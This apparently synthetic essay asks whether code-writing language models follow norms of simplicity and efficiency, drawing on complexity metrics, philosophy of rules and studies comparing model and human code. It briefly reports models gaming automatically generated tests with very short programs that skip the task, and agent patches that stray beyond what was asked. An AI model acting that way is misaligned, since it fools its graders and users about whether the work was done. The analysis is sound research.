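# Do Language Models Follow Norms of Simplicity and Efficiency When They Write Code?

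## What it would mean for a model to follow a norm of simplicity or efficiency

Programmers use large language models to write functions, repair bugs and extend existing software. Nearly every such task has many correct solutions. Functionally equivalent programs give the same outputs for the same inputs, but one may be three times as long as another, or take an hour to run when another takes a second. A test that compares only outputs cannot distinguish them, so something besides correctness determines which one a model writes.

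Programmers teach each other to keep code simple, change no more than the job needs, and avoid wasting the computer's time. A "norm" here is a standard of this kind, about how people ought to write code, rather than a pattern in how they do write it. A model has internalised a norm if the norm guides its choices without anyone asking, does so across varied and unfamiliar cases, and the model departs from it when circumstances give a reason to.

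A small task shows what is at issue. A user wants a function that takes a list of whole numbers and a series of queries, each with a start and an end position, and returns the sum of the items in each range. The most direct program in the language Python cuts out each range (a "slice") and adds it up:

```python
def range_sums(items, queries):
    answers = []
    for start, end in queries:
        answers.append(sum(items[start:end]))
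    return answers
```

Another program first builds a table of running totals, which programmers call prefix sums, and then answers each query with one subtraction:

```python
def range_sums(items, queries):
    prefix = [0]
    for item in items:
        prefix.append(prefix[-1] + item)
    answers = []
    for start, end in queries:
        answers.append(prefix[end] - prefix[start])
    return answers
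```

For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the table is 0, 3, 4, 8, 9, 14. The items from position 1 up to, but not including, position 4 add up to 9 − 3 = 6. The two programs return the same results for every list of whole numbers, provided each range lies inside the list and starts no later than it ends.

### How a model comes to write one program and not the other

Developers make a code-writing model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's numerical parameters until it predicts the next token (a short string such as a word, part of a word or a symbol) well across a huge corpus of prose and code. Post-training, which covers everything after that, usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model trains on pairs of requests and good answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and the parameters shift to make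 high-scoring answers more likely. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes the step from tuning to reinforcement as a move from "learning from examples" to "learning from outcomes". The scores can be based on human ratings, comparisons made with the help of another AI system, or automatic checks, all of which appear in the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025). For code, the automatic check is usually a set of tests.

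The finished model produces a program one token at a time. In the notation of Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, the probability of a whole answer y to a request x is a product with one factor per token:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software samples one and adds it to the text used for the next step. The two range-sum programs are identical up to the start of their second line, where one continues with `answers` and the other with `prefix`. Many current models write out some reasoning before the code, in which case the split may come earlier, in a sentence of the plan. Either way, the sampling procedure has no built-in step that compares finished programs by length or speed. Any tendency towards short or fast code must come from the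 token probabilities, as shaped by training or the wording of the request.

Training puts less pressure on models to write simple or efficient code than one might expect. Imitation rewards resemblance to the examples, whatever their quality. Tests reward any program that passes, and both range-sum programs pass on short lists. According to *RLPF* (2026), a paper that proposes rewarding speed as well, reinforcement learning for code remains "largely correctness-centric", and developers typically measure efficiency after training and leave it out of the reward. Some rewards touch on style. The one in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) has five components: tests, two checks of form, similarity to a reference solution, and warnings from Pylint, a tool that inspects code without running it. A similarity score pulls the model towards the length and layout of the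 reference, whether or not the reference is simple.

Rewards can also produce short code by accident. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a system that trains on test results, added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Without the penalty, the model repeatedly wrote very short programs that exploited odd cases in the automatically generated tests and did not do the task. Judged by length alone, these programs would have looked like evidence that the model preferred concise code.

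Even if raters consistently favour simpler code, training on their ratings does not guarantee a model that writes it. A common method, direct preference optimisation, trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Yin and colleagues give a toy case in which a model has three possible answers, with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the only training pair marks the first as preferred to the second. Training can satisfy its objective perfectly by changing the probabilities to 0.2, 0 and 0.8. This makes the preferred answer less likely than before and raises the probability of the third answer, which was in no training pair. Yin and colleagues also class efficiency, complexity and conciseness as preferences without a verifiable best answer, since a better program may exist that no one has found.

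### The maxims, and whose effort they spare

"Keep it simple, stupid" came into programming from engineering. *Kelly Johnson*, Lockheed Martin's biography of the aircraft designer, gives it as his favourite maxim. In the usual story, Johnson wanted simplicity for the sake of whoever would have to repair the plane, so he handed a team of designers a few tools and demanded a jet that an average mechanic could fix in combat with those tools alone.

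"You aren't gonna need it", or YAGNI, is a maxim from extreme programming, a method from the 1990s that replaces long planning with small steps and frequent revision. Fowler (2015), in *Yagni*, traces the phrase to a project called C3, where Chet Hendrickson listed capabilities the system would soon need and Kent Beck gave that reply to each one. The programmer Ron Jeffries, in *You’re NOT gonna need it!*, states it as an order: "Always implement things when you actually need them". Code written for a predicted need takes effort to build, delays other work, and makes each later change harder. If the prediction is wrong, somebody has to repair or remove the code. Fowler applies the maxim to features not yet in use, but not to work that makes a program easier to change or to early steps that add no complexity. He grants that following it sometimes leaves a team with a difficult change that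 would have been easy earlier, but thinks such cases are rare.

The best-known maxim about efficiency, "Premature optimization is the root of all evil," is also the one most often quoted without its context. It appears in a 1974 paper by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Its origin is uncertain, since Knuth later credited Tony Hoare, but *Premature optimization is the root of all evil* (Gerwitz, 2004) reports that Hoare, when asked, had no memory of it and suggested treating it as folklore. *Revisiting Knuth’s “Premature Optimization” Paper* (Skarupke, 2025) reprints the surrounding passage, in which Knuth defends rewriting a search loop to make it about 12 percent faster. Knuth argues that no established engineering discipline would call an easy 12 percent gain marginal. Programmers should forget small efficiencies about 97 percent of the time, Knuth writes, but should not pass up the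 critical 3 percent, which they should find by measuring because their guesses tend to be wrong. When Skarupke timed the same rewrite on a modern machine, it was about 7 percent faster on large collections and not dependably faster on small ones.

Ward Cunningham, one of the people behind extreme programming, gave another version in an interview with Venners (2004), *The Simplest Thing that Could Possibly Work*. When he and Beck got stuck, Cunningham would ask what the simplest thing was that could possibly work. They wanted to get something onto the screen, and for the moment ignored both efficiency and what a reader might think tomorrow. Cunningham's example is a linear search, which checks items one by one. A later programmer might sneer at it because a hash table (a structure that finds an item almost directly) would be faster, but would also understand it in a minute.

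"Least effort" can therefore mean effort for the writer, the reader or the machine. Cunningham's linear search was easy to write and read but made the machine do more work. Pasting in a long, familiar block of code saves the writer effort but makes more work for the reader. For a language model, ease of writing is nearly the same as probability, so the easiest program to write is the one whose tokens are most likely, and that program may be long. The norms worth testing are those that concern the reader and the machine. Structural simplicity means little code with few branches and few parts, and it serves as a proxy for the reader's effort. Runtime efficiency means using little time, memory or energy when the program runs.

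### Putting numbers on simplicity and speed

Here is a function that reports whether a list contains the same item twice:

```python
def has_duplicate(items):
    for i in range(len(items)):
        for j in range(i):
            if items[i] == items[j]:
                return True
    return False
```

`has_duplicate` has six lines of code. Lines are easy to count, but the count can mislead, as McCabe (1976) argued in *A Complexity Measure*. McCabe's example is a fifty-line program made of 25 consecutive if-statements, which can have about 33.5 million distinct paths through it. McCabe proposed measuring cyclomatic complexity instead, which treats a program as a graph whose nodes are blocks of code and whose edges are the possible moves between them. With e edges, n nodes and p separate components (one for a single function), the score is e − n + 2p. This equals the number of independent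 paths, which can be combined to form all the others. For ordinary structured code, the score is the number of decision points plus one, so `has_duplicate`, with two loops and a condition, scores 4, and the program with 25 if-statements scores 26. Adding statements that do not branch leaves the score unchanged. McCabe advised an upper limit of 10 per module and called it "reasonable, but not magical".

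Cognitive complexity is a later measure from SonarSource, a company that makes code-checking tools. It adds a point for each break in the top-to-bottom flow of the code and a further point for every level of nesting around that break. In `has_duplicate`, the outer loop adds 1, the inner loop 2 and the condition 3, for a total of 6; the early `return` adds nothing. In *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*, its designer, G. Ann Campbell, motivates the measure with two functions that both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. One adds up prime numbers through nested loops and has a cognitive complexity of 7, while the other looks up a word for a number in a flat list of cases and has a cognitive complexity of 1. In *Cognitive Complexity*, Campbell (2021) acknowledges that the rules are based on programmers' judgements about what is hard to follow, not on a mathematical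 model. Neither measure detects mistakes, such as the prime-number function including 1 in its total although 1 is not a prime.

Running time is measured differently, by how the number of basic operations grows with the size of the input. On a list of n items without duplicates, `has_duplicate` makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 499,500 for a thousand items and about 50 million for ten thousand. Programmers often call this growth rate "complexity" too. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) also uses "complexity" to mean runtime efficiency, not the number of branches.

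The body of `has_duplicate` can shrink to one line, `return len(set(items)) < len(items)`, which puts the items into a set (a collection without repeats) and checks whether the set is smaller than the original collection. For numbers or strings, the result is the same. The function now has two lines, a cyclomatic complexity of 1 and a cognitive complexity of 0, and it takes on the order of n steps but uses some extra memory. Because this version is both simpler and faster, we can't tell which norm, if either, a model that writes it was following.

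All these figures are stand-ins. Knuth's 1974 paper also addresses this, in a remark that *Premature optimisation* (bajamircea, 2019) highlights: people tend to set up an easily understood quantitative goal "instead of working directly for a qualitative goal".

### Where the two norms conflict

The range-sum programs show that a simpler program can be slower. With q queries on a list of n items, the slice program performs at most q × n additions, or about a third of that if the ends of the ranges are random. The prefix-sum program performs n additions to build its table and then q subtractions, whatever the ranges are, and it stores n + 1 extra numbers.

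| | Slice each time | Prefix sums |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 5 | 8 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 2 | 3 |
| Cognitive complexity | 1 | 2 |
| Operations, 10 queries on 1,000 items | up to 10,000 | 1,010 |
| Operations, 1,000,000 queries on 1,000,000 items | up to 1,000,000,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

Suppose the machine does a hundred million of these operations per second. The small job takes at most 0.1 milliseconds with slices and about 0.01 milliseconds with the table, a difference no user will notice. The large job takes up to 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours) with slices and 0.02 seconds with the table.

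Even in the small job, the table takes fewer operations, because with random ranges it needs less arithmetic overall after about four queries. A rule to write whichever program does the least arithmetic would therefore mean using prefix sums almost always, which is not what programmers teach. The saving clearly justifies three more lines and an extra idea for the reader to grasp when there are a million queries, but not when there are ten. Other facts can also change which program is better. If the small job sits inside a loop that runs a million times, the fraction of a millisecond lost each time adds up to about a minute and a half. If the list changes after every query, the table loses its advantage because the program has to rebuild it each time.

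### Habit and rule

Suppose a model writes the slice program for ten queries. It has conformed to the norm of simplicity, but that doesn't show that the norm guided it. H. L. A. Hart's comparison of social habits with social rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961) helps explain the difference. According to Shapiro's *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, both are regularities of behaviour, but Hart found three differences between them. First, breaking a rule draws criticism from the group. Second, the group regards that criticism as legitimate. Third, people who have a rule treat the pattern as a standard for everyone, whereas they can share a habit without noticing it or caring whether it continues. A man who takes his hat off in church because the building is warm behaves just like one who accepts that men must bare their heads there, but only the second would think he had done wrong if he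 forgot.

Hart called this acceptance of a rule the internal point of view, a standing disposition to use the pattern as a guide for one's own conduct and a basis for criticism. It does not require moral conviction, because on Hart's account people may accept a rule out of self-interest, deference to tradition or just the wish to do as others do. This makes the idea easier to apply to models, since one can ask whether a model has such a disposition without deciding whether it has beliefs or experiences. It matters what the disposition responds to, not that training instilled it, since human programmers also got their standards from teachers and from code they had read.

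Hart's idea applies imperfectly to models, because he was describing groups of people who hold one another to account, and a model that criticises convoluted code may only be reproducing criticisms from its training data. No collection of outputs can establish an inner attitude, but outputs can show whether a single standard explains a model's choices in situations where a mere habit would go wrong. Five marks of an internalised norm follow from this.

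To follow a norm of simplicity or efficiency, a model should apply it by default, even when the request mentions neither. Programmers at work seldom state their preferences, as Mokhova and colleagues observe; they just apply them. If a model writes simple code only when told to, it has shown that it can follow an instruction, but not that it follows the norm.

A model that follows a norm should also apply it consistently when it states a preference, judges code and writes code. Hart's rule-follower criticises by the same standard that he acts on. A model's stated preference is the option it chooses when it reads descriptions of the alternatives, and its revealed preference is the option it picks or writes when the alternatives are code. Mokhova and colleagues gave 13 models pairs of solutions, first as descriptions and then as code, and the models often chose one option from the descriptions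 and the opposite option from the code.

Following a norm differs most sharply from repeating a fixed pattern in that it means responding to circumstances. Knuth's maxim allows for circumstances with its 3 percent, and Fowler's does so with its exceptions. The 25 software engineers surveyed by Mokhova and colleagues also reported that project and company requirements affect how much commenting, modularity, readability and complexity matter. In the range-sum task, a model with both norms would slice for ten queries and build the table for a million. If it sliced in both cases, or built the table in both, that would suggest that the number of queries did not affect its choice.

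A norm should also carry over to unfamiliar material. Prefix sums are a textbook technique for summing ranges, and a model may have seen the task and its solution together many times in training. The technique fails for finding the largest item in each range, because a range's maximum can't be recovered from two prefix maxima the way a sum can, by subtraction. A model that reproduces the familiar pattern will therefore write a wrong program, while one that weighs repeated work against extra code can still make that tradeoff with another data structure or in a newly invented programming language.

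Finally, a model that follows the norm should keep following it through a long task. Models increasingly work as agents that edit files, run tests and decide on the next step over many turns. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports that the average number of turns rose from 50 to 130 during reinforcement learning. On any turn, the model can add a helper function that nobody needs or copy a block instead of reusing it, and the person who maintains the program has to deal with all the extra code that accumulates.

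A model could show some of these marks and lack others, or show them for simplicity but not for speed. Four other explanations could also account for much of the code it writes. It may copy common patterns, for example by summing a slice because most range-sum code in its training data does. Its habits may be side effects of post-training rewards, as when gaps in the tests let very short programs earn reward. It may be responding to the prompt, either to an open request for simple code or to a hint such as a time limit. Or it may lack the ability to write the alternative. A model that cannot write a correct prefix-sum table will sum a slice for each of a million queries, whatever standard it would otherwise apply.

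## Is model-written code simpler than human code? Why the studies disagree

Human code is the obvious baseline for judging a model's default behaviour. Models that do the same job with less code and fewer branches than people use may have taken up the norm of simplicity, while models that use more probably haven't. Researchers have made this comparison for single functions, patches (sets of edits to an existing program) and whole programs. Model code was about half the size of human code in some studies and longer in others.

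### Where models write less

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) had nine models rebuild 200 existing programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. For each task, the model received a working program and its documentation, but not the source code, and had to write a new program that behaved the same way. The models could run the original as often as they liked and choose any programming language, but they had no internet access and never saw the tests.

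The rebuilt programs were much smaller than the originals. Yang and colleagues compared sizes only in the 207 of 1,800 runs where the new program passed at least 75 percent of its tests. In those runs, the median rebuilt program had 1,173 lines, against 3,068 in the original, and 3 files, against 15. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a median of 39 functions where the originals had 133, and GPT 5.4 wrote 9 where the originals had 88. The models' functions were longer than the human ones, by 8 percent for GPT 5.4 and 62 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

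These programs are simple if simplicity means little code and few parts. But programmers also teach each other to divide a program into pieces that a reader can understand one at a time, and a thousand lines in three files may be harder to follow than three thousand lines in fifteen. GPT 5.4 typically wrote nearly all of its code in a single turn. A few large files are the easiest layout to produce that way, so the layout may have saved the model more effort than it saves a reader.

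The models' programs are probably shorter partly because they lack some of the originals' features. As of May 2026, none of the nine models had passed every test on any task, and a program could be included in the size comparison even if it failed a quarter of its tests. The tests exercised about 80 percent of the original code on average, so a model could leave out some of the rest without failing a test. The choice of language also affects length. Most of the originals were in Rust, Go, C or C++, while the models most often chose Python, which usually needs fewer lines for the same job.

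The originals had also been developed over years, unlike the copies. The median project in the benchmark was almost eight years old and had 22 contributors. Code of that age often supports old systems and includes features that few people use. No human programmers rebuilt the programs under the same conditions, and if they had, they might also have written much less code than the originals contain.

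Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, found a similar gap in single functions. They took 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from open-source projects. Three models each wrote their own version of every function from its signature (its name and inputs) and its docstring (a programmer's short description of the function). In Python, the models' versions averaged 6.6 lines and the human versions 12.8. The averages were 7.8 and 14.1 in Java, and 11.4 and 26.4 in C.

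The average cyclomatic complexity of the models' functions was 55 to 61 percent of the human figure, depending on the language. A function with no branches scores 1, so subtracting 1 gives the number of decision points, which is a more informative comparison. In Python, people used about 3.0 decision points per function and the models about 1.5. But the models also wrote about half as many lines, so the number of decision points per line was similar, at 0.24 for people and 0.22 for models. In C, the models used slightly more decision points per line than people did.

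Improta and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to things that the models left out, such as error handling, unusual cases and input checks. The study's design made such omissions likely, because the models worked from a few lines of description, while the human authors knew the surrounding project. The researchers checked the syntax of the generated functions but did not test them, so the comparison could include functions that were short because they did only part of the job. They also capped each answer at 512 tokens, which is well above the average length of the human functions but kept the models from writing the very long functions that raise the human average. The models are old or small by current standards: GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss for C, and DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder for all three languages.

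### Where models write more

Studies of software repair point the other way. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which argues that researchers should build coding agents to work better with people, compares the length of model and human patches on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark contains real problems reported to open-source Python projects, each with the fix that a human programmer wrote. Wang and colleagues used only cases where the model's patch passed all the tests. They removed new files, changes to tests and anything not written in Python, then divided the number of characters in the model's patch by the number in the human one.

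The average of this "bloat ratio" was consistently above 1 and was barely related to how many problems a model could solve. Newer models tended to write longer patches. An average of ratios can exaggerate how much longer model patches are than human ones. If one patch is twice as long as the human fix and another is half as long, the average is 1.25, although each side wrote the longer patch once. Wang and colleagues therefore also counted the patches that were more than one and a half times as long as the human fix, which made up over 15 percent of every model's successful patches.

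The researchers had two smaller models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, read each successful patch that was longer than the human one and label the causes of the extra length. A patch could have more than one cause.

| Cause of extra length | Share of the longer patches |
|---|---|
| Verbose implementation (the same logic in more words) | about 60% |
| Scope creep (changes the task did not call for) | 50–65% |
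| Overly defensive code (extra checks and error handling) | 20–30% |
| Excessive comments and documentation | 20–30% |
| Over-engineering (new layers or options nobody needs) | about 10% |

These labels depend on the instructions to the judges. The prompt told them to assume that the human patch was "the minimal, optimal solution" and to explain the extra length with one or more reasons from this list, so they could not answer that the extra code was worth having. In a separate check, both judges found that 57 percent of the successful patches behaved differently from the human fix in a way the tests did not catch. About a fifth did not do something that the human fix did. The difference in length therefore partly reflects a difference in behaviour.

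*Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026), a readability study of more recent models, also found excess. It compared human solutions to 2,735 Python tasks with those of five models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3. The tasks came from open-source projects and LeetCode, a site with programming exercises. A statistical model trained on human judgements of readability gave the two groups similar scores, with the language models slightly ahead.

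Ye and colleagues then sampled 1,000 pairs, each with a human solution and the most readable of five model solutions, and labeled the problems in the less readable of the two. In model code, the most common problem was excessive complexity, with 48 cases, followed by redundant comments, with 24. In human code, the most common problems were missing comments, with 60 cases, and inconsistent style, with 58, but there were also 41 cases of excessive complexity. These counts aren't rates, since there are far fewer labels than sampled pairs. They are better evidence of what usually goes wrong when model code is hard to read than of whether models overcomplicate code more often than people do.

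### What the comparisons hold fixed

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, had 11 models solve 200 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, 32 times each, and compared the results with human entries from before 2020. Code from all but one of the models had lower cyclomatic complexity than the human code in C and C++, but code from every model had higher cyclomatic complexity in Python.

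| Study | What the models wrote | Human code for comparison | Result for model code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Whole programs, from behaviour and documentation | Mature open-source projects | 38% of the lines, in fewer files |
| Improta and colleagues | Functions, from a short description | Functions in open-source projects | 43–55% of the lines |
| Wang and colleagues | Patches to existing Python projects | The project's own fix | Longer on average, in characters |
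| Ye and colleagues | Python functions | Project code and popular LeetCode answers | Similar readability, different faults |
| Xu and colleagues | Contest solutions | Contest entries from before 2020 | Less branching in C and C++, more in Python |

Much of the disagreement comes from the unit of comparison. A patch has to fix the bug to pass the tests, which limits how short it can be but not how long. The human fix is often already close to the minimum, so a model's patch is more likely to differ by being longer. A function written from a description and never tested can more easily be shorter than the human version, because the model can leave out half of what the human author included and still produce valid code. A model with the same habits in both settings could therefore write shorter functions than people do but longer patches.

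Improta and colleagues, for example, think the models' functions are short partly because they lack error handling, while Wang and colleagues count error handling as one reason the patches are long. Both studies judge the right amount by the human code. A function in a mature project has often gained checks after something went wrong, whereas a bug fix usually leaves the existing checks alone. The patches also come from newer models, working as agents that could read the whole project, while the functions come from earlier models that couldn't, so changes in training may explain some of the contrast.

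The programming language matters less than the Codeforces results suggest. Improta and colleagues also studied Python, and found that the models' code branched less than human code. The human code differs between the studies. A contest problem guarantees the form of its input, and nobody has to maintain the entry afterwards, so a contestant can leave out checks that a project would need. Average Python contestants may write terser programs than the average author of a library function. Xu and colleagues also tracked about 22,000 GitHub repositories linked to research papers from 2020 to 2025. Variable and function names moved towards the styles that models favour, but the code's complexity showed no clear trend as these tools spread.

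The choice of metric can also create or remove a gap. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) measured 65,663 Python programs that 73 models wrote for LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. On the easy problems, correct programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 34.5 lines and those by DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.3, but without comments and blank lines the averages were 12.6 and 12.8. A count of characters, such as the one Wang and colleagues used for patches, also includes comments.

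Composite scores can mislead in a subtler way. The maintainability index, which programmers use as a summary of how easy code is to maintain, is in its standard form

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln(V) − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln(S)

where C is the cyclomatic complexity, S the number of lines, and V the Halstead volume, which grows with the number and variety of the symbols in the code. All three quantities lower the score as they grow, so a shorter program gets a better score whether it is well written or incomplete. Halving both S and V adds about 14.8 points, or 8.7 on the common version of the index that runs from 0 to 100. Improta and colleagues found that model code scored 7 to 10 points higher than human code on that version. Since the models' functions were about half as long, size alone accounts for most of the advantage, and the researchers themselves decline to treat it as a sign of quality.

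### Whether failing programs count

A program may be short because it is unfinished. Huang and colleagues had no human baseline, but they found that, across the whole collection, programs that passed all their tests were longer on average than those that failed. The models that solved more problems also tended to write longer code with more branches. A study that pools correct and incorrect programs can therefore underestimate how complex working model code is.

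Passing programs can be longer on average than failing ones even when writing more code doesn't help a model pass. Suppose model A writes 40 lines for every problem and passes 80 percent of them, while model B writes 20 lines and passes 20 percent. If both attempt the same number of problems, the passing programs average 36 lines and the failing ones 24, although neither model's chance of passing depends on length. The pooled result in LiveCodeBench may have arisen this way. Huang and colleagues report separate figures for the best model from each of ten organisations. On problems of medium difficulty, each model's correct programs were slightly shorter on average than all the programs it wrote. On hard problems, this held for eight of the ten. For DeepSeek-R1, for example, the average was 47.8 lines for all programs and 42.1 for correct ones.

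Difficulty may still distort this comparison, because the problems a model solves are probably the easier ones in their group, and easier problems need less code. A fair test would compare one model's passing and failing attempts at the same problem. When Huang and colleagues repeated their analysis with 29 models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, the link between correctness and length was weaker. HumanEval answers are often only a few lines long, so an unfinished attempt has less to leave out.

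Length also varies between models, even among correct programs. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, correct solutions by Claude Opus 4 averaged 27 lines of code and those by OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B averaged 47. The two models didn't solve exactly the same problems, but the difference is as large as many of the gaps between models and people. An average over language models therefore depends a good deal on which models it includes.

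### The same model with different arrangements of calls

Even a single model can write at two quite different lengths. Ashrafi (2026), in *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared six ways of organising calls to a model on the HumanEval exercises. In the plainest, one call goes to a "coder", which writes the function. The other five add one or more of these roles, each played by the same model:

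- An analyst reads the exercise and drafts a plan for the coder.
- A tester reviews the code without running it and can send it back up to three times.
- A debugger runs the code on the example tests and has the coder repair it if it fails.

Ashrafi ran all six arrangements with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two models from 2024 that are far behind current ones. Both models solved all 164 exercises under each arrangement, producing 1,968 programs in total. The comparison is paired, so differences between exercises cannot explain differences between arrangements.

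| Arrangement | Median lines, GPT-4o | Median lines, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Coder alone | 5 | 6 |
| Coder and debugger | 5 | 6 |
| Analyst, coder and debugger | 5 | 6 |
| Analyst and coder | 8 | 10 |
| Analyst, coder and tester | 8 | 9 |
| Analyst, coder, tester and debugger | 8 | 9 |

The six arrangements fall into two groups of three, one lean and one heavy. Code from the heavy group had 53 to 60 percent more lines and 33 to 44 percent higher cyclomatic complexity. Every pairwise comparison across the two groups was statistically significant, and none within a group was.

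One exercise asks for the largest item in a list. With GPT-4o-mini, all three lean arrangements returned the same two lines:

```python
def max_element(l):
    return max(l)
```

The three heavy arrangements returned the same ten-line function, with a check on the type of the input, a guard against an empty list and an explicit loop. A function with those ingredients could look like this:

```python
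def max_element(l):
    if not isinstance(l, list):
        raise TypeError("expected a list")
    if not l:
        return None
    largest = l[0]
    for item in l:
        if item > largest:
            largest = item
    return largest
```

All six programs passed the tests. The short function has a cyclomatic complexity of 1 and the long one shown here has 5. They are not quite equivalent, since Python's built-in `max` raises an error for an empty list and the long function returns `None`. The exercise didn't ask for either behaviour. But the loop is unnecessary, because the long function could have kept both checks and called `max`.

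The extra code did not make the programs more reliable. With both models, two lean arrangements had the highest pass rates: a coder with a debugger, and an analyst and a coder with a debugger. The gap in the amount of code was just as clear on the exercises that all six arrangements solved (127 for GPT-4o and 124 for GPT-4o-mini), so unfinished programs don't explain it.

The reason for the split is less certain. Ashrafi suggests that the analyst leads to extra code, which the debugger removes when it repairs programs based on their actual behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the design, because the debugger acts only on programs that fail the example tests. The analyst and coder's ten-line answer to the list exercise was correct, so a debugger should have left it unchanged, yet the arrangement that added one returned the two-line version. The arrangements may differ in their prompts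 or in how they handle the analyst's plan, in a way that matters more than the debugging. Ashrafi also generated only one program per exercise and arrangement, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown.

Whatever the mechanism, the instructions and text around the coder changed how much code the same model wrote, even without a request for shorter or longer code. So we can't say how simple GPT-4o's code is without specifying the setup.

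### What a gap from the human average can show

The average for human code describes how people write code, which may differ from how they think it should be written. Closeness to that average is therefore weak evidence that a model follows a norm. A gap in either direction is also weak evidence that it doesn't, and the cause of the gap has to be known before drawing a conclusion from it.

Short code counts as following the norm only if it does everything the job requires. For example, a human's function for reading a settings file might have thirteen lines, seven of which handle a missing file and an outdated format, while the model's version has six lines that only read the file. If the description mentioned neither problem, the model may have had no reason to expect them. If missing files are common in that project, the model's function is unfinished. We can't learn from either case whether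 the model would choose the simpler of two programs that both do the whole job, and the averages for functions and rebuilt programs combine such cases.

Code is sometimes longer because it guards against errors, which can be the right choice. Checking for an empty list is useless if every caller of the function supplies at least one item, but sensible if other people's code will call it. A bare request often doesn't include enough information to tell which applies. Unnecessary checks are harder to justify when an agent is repairing a bug, since it can read the surrounding project and see which checks are already there. A model guided by a norm of simplicity should leave the check out when the callers rule out an empty list and add it when they don't. The comparisons with human code didn't vary the information available about callers, so they can't show whether a model adds checks according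 to the risk or out of habit.

The paired study comes closer to a test because it holds the model and the exercise fixed. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the two-line function and the ten-line one, so the ten-line function can't be explained by an inability to write a shorter one. But the study doesn't show that the two-line function came from a preference for simplicity. With GPT-4o-mini, the three lean arrangements produced exactly the same text on 74 percent of the exercises, while the heavy ones did so on only 10 percent. One would expect the lean arrangements to agree this often if most exercises have one very familiar short answer, and HumanEval's exercises have been public since 2021. After a bare request, `return max(l)` may be the most probable text. If an analyst's plan mentions invalid types and empty lists, the most probable text is a function that checks for them.

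## What models say they prefer and what they choose in code

When the length of a model's code depends on the setup, the code alone doesn't show a settled preference. One could also ask the model what it prefers, and two studies check whether models' answers match their choices in code. One compares the tools models recommend with the tools they use. The other compares how models choose between descriptions of programs with how they choose between the programs themselves.

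### Importing a library the job doesn't need

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models programming tasks without naming the tools to use. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-Coder. The first experiment concerned libraries, packages of ready-made code that a program can import as dependencies.

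Each model answered 525 Python tasks from the benchmark BigCodeBench three times. The three libraries that all eight models used most were NumPy (numerical work), pandas (tables) and Matplotlib (charts). The benchmark's reference solution did not use NumPy in 35 to 45 percent of the tasks where a model imported it, depending on the model. The range was 19 to 24 percent for pandas and 4 to 8 percent for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, so the models' extra imports were mostly NumPy.

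Suppose a job calls for the average of a list of whole numbers. Python can do this unaided:

```python
def average(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

With NumPy, the function could look like this:

```python
import numpy as np

def average(values):
    return np.mean(values)
```

Both versions have a cyclomatic complexity of 1, and NumPy adds only the import line. But whoever runs the NumPy version has to install the library, keep it compatible with the rest of the project and update it to fix security flaws. The principle "You aren't gonna need it" is meant to prevent this kind of extra work, which counts of lines and branches don't measure.

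The 45 percent figure probably overstates the waste. NumPy may be a reasonable choice even where the reference solution doesn't use it, since the reference is only one good answer. Pandas, Matplotlib and scikit-learn also need NumPy, so importing it alongside one of them adds a line of code but nothing new to install. The prompt also required the models to "import and use at least one external library".

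The researchers tested how much that instruction mattered by trying three other prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder. The models used the common libraries about as often when the prompt made an external library optional or did not mention one. Imports fell clearly only when the prompt asked the models to use the standard library, which comes with Python, unless something else was strictly necessary.

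Popularity explains this pattern well. Very many Python files begin with `import numpy as np`, so a model is likely to begin the same way. The models used pandas in 58 percent of the tasks and never used Polars, a newer library for the same work. When Twist and colleagues asked for the initial code for a web server, 88 percent of the responses used the older library Flask and 9 percent used the newer FastAPI.

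Choosing a popular library over a new one can also be good practice because colleagues already know it, so a norm of simplicity might favour pandas over Polars. But that norm gives no reason to import NumPy when plain Python works equally well. The unneeded imports are therefore better evidence of a habit than the neglect of newer libraries is.

### Recommending C++ and writing Python

The second experiment let the models choose the programming language. On six sets of short tasks, they used Python for 90 to 97 percent of the problems. Twist and colleagues then described five projects for which they considered Python a poor choice, mostly because of speed, and collected 100 responses to each description from each of eight models. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, or 58 percent. No model used Rust, a language designed for fast programs without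 memory errors.

In the third experiment, the researchers asked each model to rank the best languages for the same projects, and averaged three rankings. The top recommendation matched the language the model had used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations of model and project. For a low-latency trading platform, where delays of a fraction of a second cost money, seven of the eight models ranked C++ first and the other ranked Rust first, yet seven of the eight used Python most often.

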